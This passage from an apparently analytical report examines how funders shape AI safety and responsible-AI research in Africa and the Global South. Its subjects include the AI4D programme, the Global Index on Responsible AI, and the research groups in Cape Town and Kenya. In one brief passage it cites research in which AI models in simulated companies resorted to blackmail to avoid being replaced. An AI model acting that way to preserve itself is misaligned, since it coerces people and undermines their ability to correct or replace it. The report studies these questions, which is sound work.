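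A government that made rules for keeping advanced models under control might still have scored for them, either in this area or under "human oversight and determination", another of the 19 areas. But it could not have gained much, because under the first edition's formula a perfect score on all three pillars of an area adds only 100/19 points, or about 5.3. The seven human rights areas together contribute up to 37. A government that already had strong technical standards for accuracy might have gained nothing by planning for the loss of control of a foreign model.

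In 2024, Adams and colleagues found that only 34 countries had frameworks for technical safety and security standards, and called the lack of safety measures "deeply concerning". They promised that the second edition would cover "frontier technologies, such as generative AI". They seem to have used "frontier" to mean new kinds of product rather than severe risks, so it is another word that development funders' grantees and frontier-safety funders use differently.

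By 2026 AI safety and security had become one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance. The Global Center criticized governments for treating safety as a technical problem and neglecting human harms, and pointed to credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries. Only 49 countries had frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. A frontier-safety funder would probably welcome the growth in technical safeguards and ask whether they were good enough for the most capable models. None of the ten main findings the Global Center announced mentions loss of control.

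The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) lists existential risks alongside malicious use, deception and breaches of privacy, and assesses countries' policies, technical safeguards and international cooperation. The Global Center's narrower list, which leaves out the most extreme risks, therefore reflects a choice about what to measure that follows naturally from its starting point in human rights.

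The Global Center on AI Governance has since become more involved in safety. According to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), it is a partner in the AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town and has led a white paper on an African agenda for AI safety. A later edition of the index might therefore cover a wider range of risks.

### How AI4D measures its success

AI4D's results framework has two outcomes. The first is that governments enact responsible AI policies and regulations, and FCDO measures it by the number of countries in Africa and Asia that improve their score on the Global Index. The second concerns AI tools that help solve development problems, and FCDO measures it by how many of these tools grow, how many people they reach and how much extra money they attract.

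The six outputs, one level below the outcomes, describe more directly what grantees do. Under the first output, grantees included policymakers in their research 66 times in the year to March 2025, against a target of 20. They also published 13 documents for policymakers and informed 11 new policies or regulations, which was the target. FCDO gave this output an A++, its highest mark of the review.

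FCDO originally counted the policies that AI4D informed under the first outcome. During the year it moved this measure to the outputs, along with a count of how often people sought out African institutions for their expertise. The index was then the only measure of whether AI policy had improved. Releasing the index's first edition was also a programme milestone, so AI4D uses the index both as a product and as a measure of what its other products achieved.

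FCDO recorded only baselines in the first year and expects to report a positive result in its 2026/27 review. A positive result based on the published scores would mean little, because the new method may have raised scores in many African countries that did nothing. In its *Open Call* (2025), an advertisement for web developers, the Global Center on AI Governance promised comparisons over time in the second edition. FCDO would largely avoid the problem if it used 2024 scores that the Global Center had recalculated by the new method.

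Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a country with an unadjusted score of 40 for frameworks and a coefficient of 0.5 gets 20 points on that pillar. If its courts improve and the coefficient rises to 0.6, the pillar score becomes 24 and the total rises by 1.6 points. Under the first edition's rules, AI4D could count this country as a success even if it had passed no AI policy.

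Even when AI policy really improves, measuring the programme's effect requires a comparison with countries that had no AI4D laboratory. If 30 of the 39 African countries in the second edition had improved, including nine of the 11 with a laboratory, FCDO's indicator would be 30. But 82% of the countries with a laboratory would have improved, against 75% of the others, and that difference of seven percentage points would be a much better estimate of the programme's effect. Even this might be an overestimate, since IDRC presumably chose countries with promising universities and willing ministries.

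### Is the measure circular?

A critic could object that AI4D's donors pay some people to write policies and others to score them, then treat the scores as proof that the money was well spent. The Global Center produces the scores and also runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which FCDO lists among the partners whose work should help countries raise their scores. AI4D has also given the observatory a grant to improve coordination between its policy hubs.

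The Global Center also advises governments. It runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India, and its staff have contributed to national AI strategies. Its collaborators on the first edition of the index, which scores such strategies, included Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology. The head of an AI4D laboratory at the university contributed to Ghana's strategy. The laboratory head may not have worked on the index, but the university was involved in both the index and the strategy.

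In Kenya, the index may have influenced the policy it later scored. FCDO says AI4D grantees contributed to Kenya's strategy. The Global Index on Responsible AI's *Invitation to Collaborate*, which sought partners for the second edition, says findings from the first edition informed the strategies of Kenya and Colombia. EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* makes a similar claim, but EWMI is a partner of the index, so it is not an independent source. Kenya ranked third in Africa on the index in 2026.

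AI4D's defenders can reasonably reply that a programme needs some measure of its outcomes and that the alternatives are worse. A count of policies "informed" by AI4D depends heavily on grantees' own reports. The index at least uses the same questions everywhere, has several layers of review and publishes its data. The Global Center built the indicators from principles that UNESCO and the OECD had already agreed, and checked the framework with civil society groups.

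The scores also give little sign that the Global Center favours its home region or its donors. Africa has the lowest average of any region, and South Africa, where the Global Center is based, is not among the six African countries above the global average. Egypt, which has no AI4D laboratory, came second on the continent. The Global Center also reported unacceptable uses of AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, all of which have AI4D laboratories.

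But even with honest scoring, people who write strategies may choose topics that raise their country's score. Suppose an adviser has room for one more chapter and must choose between gender equality and the failure of a foreign model that local banks depend on. The index's first edition scored gender equality as a separate area, and in a country with no gender framework, a full score for one could add as much as 2.1 points. The chapter on the model's failure might add nothing. If the adviser's donor counts rising scores, she has a reason to choose gender, even if she thinks the country needs both.

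Nobody has shown that advisers do this. The spread of unimplemented policies would fit the idea, but UNESCO's recommendation and plain imitation could explain it equally well. IDRC did intend the index to affect governments, though. IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* says the project will lead to "incentives" and help inform policies and strategies.

FCDO could reduce both problems cheaply by reporting results separately for countries with and without AI4D support, and by checking them against a ranking it doesn't fund. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 countries on a 12-point scale that includes budgets, institutions, legal and ethical grounding, and monitoring. Egypt and Ethiopia came top, followed by Kenya. Nigeria, which leads Africa on the Global Index, was not in the top three, and Ethiopia is not above the global average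 on that index. The two rankings cover slightly different periods, but they also use different criteria, so a donor that relies on one of them accepts its definition of good policy.

### The strategies that AI4D helped write

FCDO's strongest claim about policy is that "this year alone" AI4D grantees helped draft the AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. The table shows the status of the strategies in April 2026, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026), and includes Egypt for comparison.

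| Strategy | Status in April 2026 | Country's 2026 index score |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Adopted 2023 | Not above global average |
| Ghana | Adopted 2023 | 38.4 |
| Nigeria | Adopted 2025 | 45.9 |
| Kenya | Adopted 2025 | 39.5 |
| Uganda | Under development | Not above global average |
| South Africa | Policy framework 2024, strategy under development | Not above global average |
| African Union | Adopted 2024 | Not scored |
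| Egypt | Adopted 2020, updated 2025 | 41.3 |

FCDO's review covers the year from April 2024, but the OECD dates the Ghanaian and Senegalese strategies to 2023. If the OECD's dates are right, AI4D cannot have helped draft those two strategies in the year that FCDO describes, though it may have done so earlier. The governments may have kept revising the strategies, or the OECD may have used the date of an early version. The OECD's dates may also be unreliable, since its list has Zimbabwe under two different years and Lesotho as both finished and unfinished. FCDO separately says that grantees helped Ghana and Senegal carry out their strategies, and it may have confused that help with help in drafting them.

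Nigeria is the best example of how a strategy can raise a score. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* (2026) reports that it rose from 80th in the world in 2024 to 38th in 2026. A change of scale affects ranks less than scores, so Nigeria probably did improve relative to other countries. According to TechEconomy, its communications minister, Bosun Tijani, welcomed the recognition for the national AI strategy and for a scheme to train three million people in technical skills.

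Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) describes the index's praise for the strategy's commitments on AI literacy and teacher training, for the three-million scheme, and for the protection of children's data under a 2023 law and a 2025 directive. Of these, FCDO claims a part only in the strategy. Even if the whole strategy had come from AI4D, the programme could claim only some of Nigeria's rise.

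### Rights, inclusion and frontier risk in the strategies

The strengths that Media Rights Agenda lists for Nigeria all concern skills, privacy and children, which closely fit rights-and-inclusion research. None concerns loss of control. But an index of responsible AI would be expected to highlight such strengths, so the list is weak evidence of what else Nigeria's strategy contains. The African Union's strategy calls for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI. "Trustworthy", like "safe", could cover anything from biased loan decisions to models that resist correction.

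Le360 reports that Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria have adopted new measures on AI safety, a category that in the index probably covers technical standards and security. Only Nigeria is among the six countries whose strategies FCDO says its grantees helped write. But FCDO also lists Ethiopia as having an AI4D laboratory, and one of the policy hubs covers West and Central Africa, including Côte d'Ivoire. Five countries with such different levels of contact with AI4D are too few to suggest that the programme either encourages safety measures or crowds them out.

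Egypt is a useful comparison for Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana because it is a large African country with an adopted strategy but no AI4D laboratory, and FCDO claims no part in that strategy. Egypt scored 41.26 on the 2026 index, while the other three averaged 41.30. Their average would be lower if it included Senegal, Uganda and South Africa. Egypt therefore did about as well on this rights-based measure as the most successful countries that had AI4D's help.

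This weakens the idea that African governments write rights-based AI policy only because development funders pay for it. But Nigeria and Kenya might have scored lower without AI4D. Egypt had a head start, having published its first strategy in 2020, the year AI4D Africa began. Mauritius and Tunisia also adopted strategies by 2022, and neither has an AI4D laboratory. Governments evidently have their own reasons for writing these documents, such as attracting investors and keeping up with their neighbours.

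Countries can also reach similar totals by earning points in very different areas. Egypt could have earned its points for skills and public services, for example, and Kenya for labour and gender. The best test of framing would be to read the strategies and check whether each one mentions severe harm from the most capable models, makes an agency responsible for it, and sets aside money for it. If only Egypt's strategy did this, development funding would be one possible explanation. If none of the four did, the explanation would more likely be something they share, such as having no company that builds these models.

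### Whose influence?

FCDO says variously that governments "consulted" grantees, that grantees "contributed to" drafts, and that AI4D evidence "informed" policies. These are different levels of influence. A ministry might invite 40 experts to a workshop and ignore most of them, or it might ask one expert to write a chapter. FCDO could say in either case that experts "contributed to" the draft.

Many of the experts also have more than one funder. The AI4D laboratory at Kwame Nkrumah University has worked with Google and with the French embassy, which awarded it a €1.03 million grant. The laboratory's head, who contributed to Ghana's strategy, was also receiving money from FCDO's regional office for policy work. If the strategy contains a passage on inclusive AI, that passage could reflect AI4D's framing, another funder's, or a view a Ghanaian engineer already held before any of these funders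 arrived.

UNESCO's recommendation was in place more than two years before Britain joined AI4D, so officials who wanted a section on human rights could have started there without talking to an AI4D grantee. Adams and colleagues call UNESCO's work the main way in which countries build capacity in responsible AI. FCDO says that AI4D's policy hub in West Africa, run by the advocacy firm Niyel, also helps governments "respond to positive global pressure". In such cases the hub may pass on ideas from elsewhere.

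Dated drafts would help to separate these influences. Suppose a grantee proposed an unusual measure in writing, such as a public register of the algorithms that welfare offices use. If the measure appeared in the final strategy but not in the ministry's previous draft or UNESCO's text, the grantee was probably responsible for including it. A general commitment to fairness would not show the grantee's influence, since almost any adviser might have suggested it.

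Omissions are harder to trace to funders. If a strategy does not mention loss of control, its drafts will not show whether an adviser with a different funder would have raised it, or whether the ministry would have listened.

The claims in FCDO's review also make the strategies weaker evidence that governments themselves asked for rights-and-inclusion research. If AI4D grantees helped write Kenya's priorities, some of the demand for this research may have come from the funder's own programme.

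## Research groups under different funders: cases compared

British and Canadian aid pays for the University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, and frontier-safety funders have paid for a research fellowship that the same part of the university helps to run. Comparing groups with different funders shows what researchers do with each kind of money in more detail than grant records or national strategies can. The comparison is most useful when the groups share a city or a university, because location then can't explain why their topics differ.

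### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The hub opened on 28 September 2025. The university's AI Initiative leads it together with the Global Center on AI Governance, the think tank that produces the Global Index. According to IDRC, the hub is the first AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa to specialise in policy and governance.

The Global Center on AI Governance says the hub focuses mainly on AI risks that fall hardest on marginalised groups, particularly women and girls. Much of the current research examines gendered harms "through a decolonial feminist lens", which treats sexism and the legacy of colonialism as connected. Through meetings with community organisations, which they call learning circles, researchers are building a classification and a register of the harms women and girls experience.

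The university's teaching plans are closer to what a frontier-safety funder might support. The UCT AI Initiative lists a technical AI safety course in mathematics, quarterly hackathons, exchanges with AI safety researchers abroad, and workshops on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to see how it fails. It plans places for 15 honours students (in South Africa, honours is a separate postgraduate degree), four master's students and one doctoral student.

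These plans could lead to either kind of research. Someone who learns red-teaming might test whether a model produces fake sexual images of real women, or whether it helps a user make a pathogen. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines AI safety as technical work to make systems reliable and avoid new or worse harms, which is almost the definition Adams and Stone used for the index. It defines AI security as defending AI systems against deliberate attack. Neither definition clearly covers a system that reliably pursues a goal nobody intended. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) reports a broader aim, to understand the effects of "advanced AI" and test ways of reducing its risks.

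*UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) reports the speeches at the hub's launch. Jonathan Shock, who directs the AI Initiative and co-leads the hub, called existential risks important but said that much of the field had concentrated on them. He wanted urgent work on election disinformation, surveillance and jobs. Emily Middleton, from Britain's science and technology department, mentioned the digital divide, online violence against women and unrepresentative training data. Shock spoke alongside officials from the countries that pay for the hub, so his speech is weak evidence of what he would study with other funding.

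Aid money for "safety" probably didn't change what the Global Center studies. The first edition of its index already scored gender equality, and its African Observatory, which AI4D also funds, already supported women working in AI. The register of harms is new work, though, and the staff openly argue that safety should include such harms, so "relabelling" isn't quite the right word. They have extended an existing interest and called it "safety", a term some other researchers use for something else.

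The funding may have added technical AI safety to the university's teaching, if the course runs as planned, but interest in the topic came first. Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* (2023) advertised an introduction to technical AI safety research two years before the hub opened. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe a priority.) The first honours theses will be better evidence than the course title of which risks students study. If several concern loss of control, AI4D will have funded frontier-risk research without ever describing it as a goal.

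### An African agenda for AI safety

The hub grew out of a white paper, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which set out the risks that AI poses to Africa and proposed a plan. The Global Center then partnered with the university.

At least 14 of the paper's 25 authors worked at organisations that AI4D has funded, including seven at the Global Center. Another, Matthew Smith, worked at IDRC itself and had co-written the 2018 white paper that limited AI4D's agenda to short- and medium-term risks. But the authors also included Cecil Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan, who had written about AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. The paper's definition of AI safety covers existential risks as well as ethical, social and environmental ones.

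It discusses a much narrower range of risks than that definition covers. It mentions "remote" risks that could be catastrophic, then adopts malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that many governments back. Under these it discusses ten subjects, including surveillance, manipulation of public opinion, dependence on American and Chinese companies, cybercrime, bias, jobs and electronic waste.

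In Segun and colleagues' paper, loss of control appears in only one heading, "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control". The text below it covers drones, mercenaries, terrorist propaganda and armed groups that might capture AI-enabled weapons. In each case the danger comes from people with bad intentions or poor oversight, not from an AI system that resists correction. The International AI Safety Report puts loss of control under malfunction, next to reliability and bias. Segun and colleagues kept reliability and bias there but moved the words "loss of control" to a section about weapons. They also left out biological attacks, although they discussed AI tools that find weaknesses in government websites.

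The authors had relevant evidence, since one of their footnotes cites Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment, in which models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The authors cite this research only to support their doubt that current language models can overcome problems such as errors in mathematics.

IDRC's involvement might explain the omission, but so might the paper's purpose, which was to map Africa's "distinctive risk profile". A search for distinctively African risks will tend to leave out shared ones, such as loss of control, whoever funds it. The aid rule has a similar effect.

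Lack of computing power may have mattered too. Segun and colleagues say that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models. But including loss of control in a list of risks doesn't require such tests, so the shortage is a poor reason for leaving it out.

### The 26.8% figure and the five-point plan

The paper's best-known figure is that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. It comes from the first edition of the Global Index, which required evidence in just one of its three pillars. Work by a university or a company was therefore enough, even if the government had done nothing.

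Other people have since made the figure sound more precise than it is. Luma's *Reading Group & Discussion*, a notice for a Cape Town evening on the paper, gives it as the share of African states with "concrete AI safety activity". This leaves out accuracy and reliability, as well as the fact that the index didn't cover every African country. The evidence also ends in November 2023, so it excludes South Africa's 2024 policy framework. Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three pillars, and the government document cited for it mainly called for a future plan.

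The figure supports the claim that few African institutions were working on AI safety in a broad sense. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) cites it alongside the lack of an African AI safety institute. The figure doesn't show how many countries had considered loss of control, which could be far fewer than 11.

Segun and colleagues propose five measures:

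- a human rights approach to AI safety, with legal safeguards and a say for affected communities;
- an African AI safety institute;
- teaching the public about AI and its risks;
- an early warning system for fake content and manipulation, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The institute and the forum could help with frontier risks. The authors want the institute to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, and the forum to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. A government worried about loss of control would want both. The other three proposals mostly address harms from AI in use.

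The new hub carries out part of this plan. The authors called for a research centre, and IDRC and FCDO then paid for one. Because an IDRC employee was among the authors, this order of events doesn't show who influenced whom. It would otherwise be good evidence that researchers persuaded a funder.

### AI Safety South Africa

AI Safety South Africa, a small organisation that trains researchers, is also based in Cape Town. According to an appeal on Manifund, it received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute to study how well tests of AI models work. Britain therefore pays for research in Cape Town on gendered harms from its aid budget and on evaluating models through its science department. It has no single view of AI that forces researchers there to choose between the two subjects.

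The organisation ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship from January to April 2026 in partnership with the university's AI Initiative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* names the foundation itself, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders. Ten fellows took part, about one in 100 applicants. They came from South Africa, Sudan and six countries outside Africa, and their mentors worked at Google DeepMind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions.

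The main funder set the topics. The appeal told donors that fellows would work "in line with" the Cooperative AI Foundation's research objectives. These cover the safety of many AI systems acting together, AI that helps people cooperate, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more decisions. Donors could pay for a fellow to study another subject under a "wildcard" track. IDRC's themes and its requirement to address gender similarly narrow the choice of topics, although the subjects are very different.

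The projects were less distinctive than this description suggests. At the closing event, two fellows presented a tool for exploring whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in a debate. Another fellow presented a test of whether agents share private information appropriately, and another had studied when similar agents cooperate. A development funder might well have supported the privacy project as responsible AI.

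The staff came mostly from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. Leo Hyams, the founder, was lead author of a workshop paper on predicting how AI performs on long tasks. Imaan Khadir directed Effective Altruism South Africa and has a master's degree in development policy. Benjamin Sturgeon, the strategic director, introduced technical AI safety at the 2023 workshop as an independent researcher. The hub's leaders are university academics and policy researchers. Its co-leader Rachel Adams was a lead drafter of the African Union's AI strategy.

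AI Safety South Africa also appears to describe itself broadly in public. TimesLIVE's *Why Africa needs its own voice in global AI safety debate* (2025) introduced its work by mentioning "biased systems" and "unchecked automation", and raised the question of how AI could serve people. These are a journalist's words, but a newspaper reader might have found it hard to distinguish the organisation from the hub.

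### The ILINA Program in Kenya

ILINA is a research programme that began as a seminar and fellowship for talented Africans, with in-person seminars in Nairobi. Its funders are harder to identify. In a Manifund appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it asked donors for stipends of $12,000 per fellow so that more Africans could work on "AI x risk", meaning existential risk from AI. ILINA was clearly seeking frontier-safety money, but the appeal does not show who gave.

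The research topics ILINA Program offered were at first plainly about frontier risk. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* asked for projects on preventing large biological attacks, on using existing law to prevent catastrophe, and on making governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. The last topic presupposes that the risk is important and is about how to persuade others. The first item on the list referred applicants to a collection of research ideas by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute. An agenda can therefore come from a major hub through a reading list as well as through a funding call.

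The next list, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, is broader. Its seven areas include African AI policymaking, the influence of European AI law, whistleblower protection, and harms in the Global South that would not occur without frontier AI. Fellows can test whether models help with surveillance and censorship, as well as with biological and chemical weapons. The list still refers to catastrophic risks but no longer uses the word "existential".

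ILINA thus moved towards subjects that development funders also favour, just as AI4D was adopting the word "safety". No public evidence links the move to a change of funder, and it could have other explanations. African governments were writing more AI policy by then, companies had released AI agents, and fellows may have asked for topics more relevant to their own countries. If AI4D had been funding ILINA, observers might have attributed the same change to the funder's influence.

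ILINA's methods are mainly legal and conceptual. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, trained as a lawyer in Nairobi and at Harvard and is a doctoral student at Cambridge. The Institute for Law & AI's page on him lists his recent subjects as liability for highly capable AI, the Global South's part in governing catastrophic risk, and algorithmic discrimination. The last is a standard subject of rights-and-inclusion research, so his work isn't confined to catastrophic risk, even though he heads a group devoted to it.

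### Can countries without frontier companies affect catastrophic risk?

Most research on governing catastrophic AI risk is about the United States, China and Europe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) that this is a mistake, and that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could influence whether dangerous AI appears. All three belonged to ILINA. They treat catastrophe as plausible without arguing for it again, and make four claims about this influence.

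The first claim is that some of these countries could host the computers that train highly capable AI, which would make their domestic rules important. India had already built 18 supercomputers, four of them on a list of the world's 500 fastest. The second is that governments in the Global South can regulate the work of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, if companies keep using the method and keep hiring workers there. The third is that when companies publish their models openly, people in any country can train them further and make them more dangerous.

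The fourth claim is based on two historical cases. Developing countries have influenced international rules on climate change and drug patents, partly through the arguments they adopted. On patents, they argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property, and on climate, many argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back growth. Abungu and colleagues raise the possibility that these countries might oppose strict safety rules if they came to believe that they need highly capable AI in order to develop.

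The first two claims depend on how easily companies can go elsewhere. A country that hosts one of many data centres has little leverage if the developer can move the next training run abroad. A country whose workers provide human feedback also has little leverage if workers in another country can provide it instead. The claim about open models is stronger, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. The historical claim probably applies to the most countries, since even a country with no data centres can vote and bargain.

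Abungu and colleagues also criticise frontier-safety funding. They point out in a footnote that Open Philanthropy, which they call by far the leading grantmaker in the field, preferred specialists in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China when hiring AI policy staff in 2023. If they are right, this preference left out useful research on catastrophic risk itself, which shows that a funder can neglect a region as well as a type of harm.

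Abungu, Marie Victoire Iradukunda and colleagues wrote a related 2024 paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Segun and colleagues cite it to support their statement that AI's risks to African communities are no less urgent than elsewhere, and may be more severe because these communities are already vulnerable. This argument is probably the best link between the two kinds of research, because a catastrophe that begins in California would do the most damage where hospitals, banks and governments are least able to cope. In the African agenda, however, the argument mainly serves to introduce harms that are already happening.

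### Nepal, Buenos Aires and the Global South Network

Groups in Asia and Latin America show a similar division. Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal* requests money for the country's first AI safety fellowship. Participants would study the AI Safety Atlas, an existing textbook, in groups of five for five weeks and then develop a technical or policy project. The organisers hope to support the best three to five projects with mentors and computing power.

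In Argentina, computer scientists Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé organised the scholarships that Open Philanthropy funded at the University of Buenos Aires. The Nepalese programme starts with an imported textbook, whereas the Argentine one uses researchers already at the university as supervisors. These supervisors may have more freedom to change the research topic, but according to Longterm Wiki, the money came through a request for work on building capacity to address risks from transformative AI.

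Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil are founding partners of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which 15 organisations from Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere have joined. Its launch event, held on 20 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in India, was titled *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (Digital Watch, 2026). The organisers evidently saw "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI" as much the same thing.

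Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of how well AI works in several languages;
- a classification of gendered harms, partly by the Global Center;
- guidance for governments that buy AI;
- better methods of evaluation, developed with ITS Rio and applied to effects on jobs;
- an assessment of AI tools for doctors and other health workers.

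None of these is mainly about loss of control or biological attacks, but the network's evaluations could reveal dangers that English-language tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages, the phrase for this translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI health tool might miss the emergency. A frontier-safety researcher could check whether a model that refuses dangerous requests in English also refuses them in local languages such as Chichewa.

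The Global Center's account of the network lists its members and speakers but no funder. Speakers at the launch came from the Gates Foundation, Microsoft, Cognizant, the United Nations and the governments of India and Kenya. These organisations do not necessarily fund the network, although Digital Watch reports that Microsoft made commitments on infrastructure and data sharing. Abhishek Singh of India's AI programme said his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier. The Indian government wanted tests in the country's 22 official languages, and that request may have shaped the network's choice of topics as much as any foreign funder did.

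The gender project also shows why cases are hard to separate by funder. The Global Center is classifying gendered harms for the AI4D hub and has joined the network's project on the same subject. If it uses one classification for both, British and Canadian aid will have helped pay for a network whose other funders nobody has named.

### One organisation with several funders

The Global Center names seven funders, including IDRC, FCDO, the Gates Foundation, GIZ, South Africa's science department and Luminate, a philanthropic foundation. Its list of funders leaves out Google and Meta, which it lists as partners even though it says both companies commissioned work.

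The Global Center's topics differ by funder. For Luminate, it wrote about technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, and connected digital harms to a long history of extraction. For Google, it drafted model rules for supervised trials of new AI products and wrote training materials for African data protection authorities. For Meta, it wrote a report on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey while balancing innovation with safety. For the Gates Foundation, it led a network of experts who supported 50 projects and asked whether generative AI is useful and safe in poorer countries.

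Of these cases, this one comes closest to the same researchers working under different funders. A multinational company saves money when neighbouring countries have similar rules, and a foundation that pays for AI tools wants to know if they work, so each sponsor got a subject that suited it. But commissioning means paying for work on a given subject, so the match is unsurprising. These commissions are more like the consultancy that worried Mamdani at Makerere than like a grant that draws a scientist away from an old interest.

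The Google work carries a further risk, because data protection authorities regulate Google's use of personal data. A company that pays for its regulator's training materials could benefit from what the materials leave out. There is no evidence that Google weakened these materials, and the toolkit covers accountability and impact assessments.

None of these sponsors appears to have asked for research on loss of control, so the Global Center's record can't show whether its staff would study that subject if paid to. A grant from Coefficient Giving with no gender requirement would be an informative test, especially if the same people worked on it.

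Funders and researchers also overlap, since some researchers help evaluate grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the technology investor Jaan Tallinn on which grants to make, had a "Fairness Track" in its 2025 round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár among the track's evaluators. They had written *AI safety for everyone*, a paper that Segun and colleagues cite in their African agenda.

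Adan, who helped write both the catastrophic-risk paper and the African agenda, now works with the Centre for AI Security and Access. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommended a further $20,000 to $30,000 for the Centre if other donors came forward. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* records that Michelle Malonza, Adan's co-author in 2023, moderated a discussion of safe AI for Africa at the summit in India, with the Global Center's legal director on the panel. Researchers this well connected know about other questions, so a funder is unlikely to steer them merely by not mentioning a subject.

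### What the pairs can show

| Group | Funding | Topics | Methods and outputs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Hub, Cape Town | IDRC and FCDO | Gendered harms; planned teaching on technical safety | Community meetings, register of harms, courses | Academics and policy researchers |
| AI Safety South Africa, Cape Town | Open Philanthropy, UK AI Security Institute | Evaluating models; groups of AI agents | Experiments, theory, research posters | AI researchers and effective altruism organisers |
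| ILINA, Kenya | Has sought frontier-safety donors | Catastrophic risk, law, African AI policy | Legal analysis, some tests of models | Lawyers and junior researchers |
| AI Safety Nepal | Seeking donors | Introductory AI safety | Discussion groups, small projects | Students and professionals |
| Buenos Aires scholarships | Open Philanthropy | AI safety | Supervised student research | Computer scientists and students |
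| Global South Network | Not named | Languages, gender, procurement, jobs, health | Evaluation of AI in use | Civil society groups, universities, companies |

The groups' research topics mostly match their funders' framings, as predicted. The two Cape Town groups are the most informative pair because they share a city, a university partner and partial funding from the same government. South Africa's own needs therefore can't explain why one studies abuse of women and the other studies interactions between AI agents.

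Lack of computing power isn't a good explanation either. The fellowship's organisers budgeted about $410 per fellow for computing, 2% of the $20,500 total, although a cloud company also supplied processors. ILINA's legal research needs hardly any computing power. Segun and colleagues are probably right that African groups can't afford large automated tests of frontier models, but much other frontier-risk research is cheap.

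Selection remains a very plausible explanation. Sturgeon was teaching AI safety in 2023, before AI Safety South Africa received the grants its appeal describes, and the Global Center cared about human rights and inequality before there was a hub. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa* describes a group that taught technical safety and governance for a year without external funding. The group received more than 150 applications, accepted 40 learners and gave certificates to 22. Its volunteers chose what to teach without a funder's direction, though they may have hoped to attract a funder. A shortage of volunteers and teaching resources kept the group small, so a frontier-safety grant could enlarge it without changing anyone's mind.

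Publication records from before the grants would help to show whether funders chose groups that already shared their priorities or changed what the groups studied. Suppose that 80% of one group's papers after funding concern rights and inclusion, compared with 10% of another's, a gap of 70 percentage points. If the gap was already 65 points before either group had a grant, funding could account for at most five points, assuming the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. These organisations are young and may have published too few papers before their grants to measure the earlier gap, in which case researchers would have to use the publications of individual staff instead.

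The university's AI Initiative allows a better comparison than any pair of organisations because Shock and his colleagues work with both funders. Someone could record what the hub's honours students and the Cooperative AI fellows wanted to study on arrival, and compare that with the work they finished. The hub has planned its work for three years. If its staff and students are still working on AI safety after the AI4D money ends, they will differ from the British thematic grant holders in Madsen and Nielsen's study, who mostly did not continue with their funded topics after their grants ended.

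## What researchers, funders and the public say in interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys can show whether researchers wanted to change topic, which publication records cannot. Staff of community organisations have told interviewers that funders largely chose the problems their AI projects tackled. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking whether AI researchers in Africa, Asia or Latin America would study other risks if their funders let them. There is some evidence from South Africa that local people share development funders' concerns.

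### Community organisations and their AI projects

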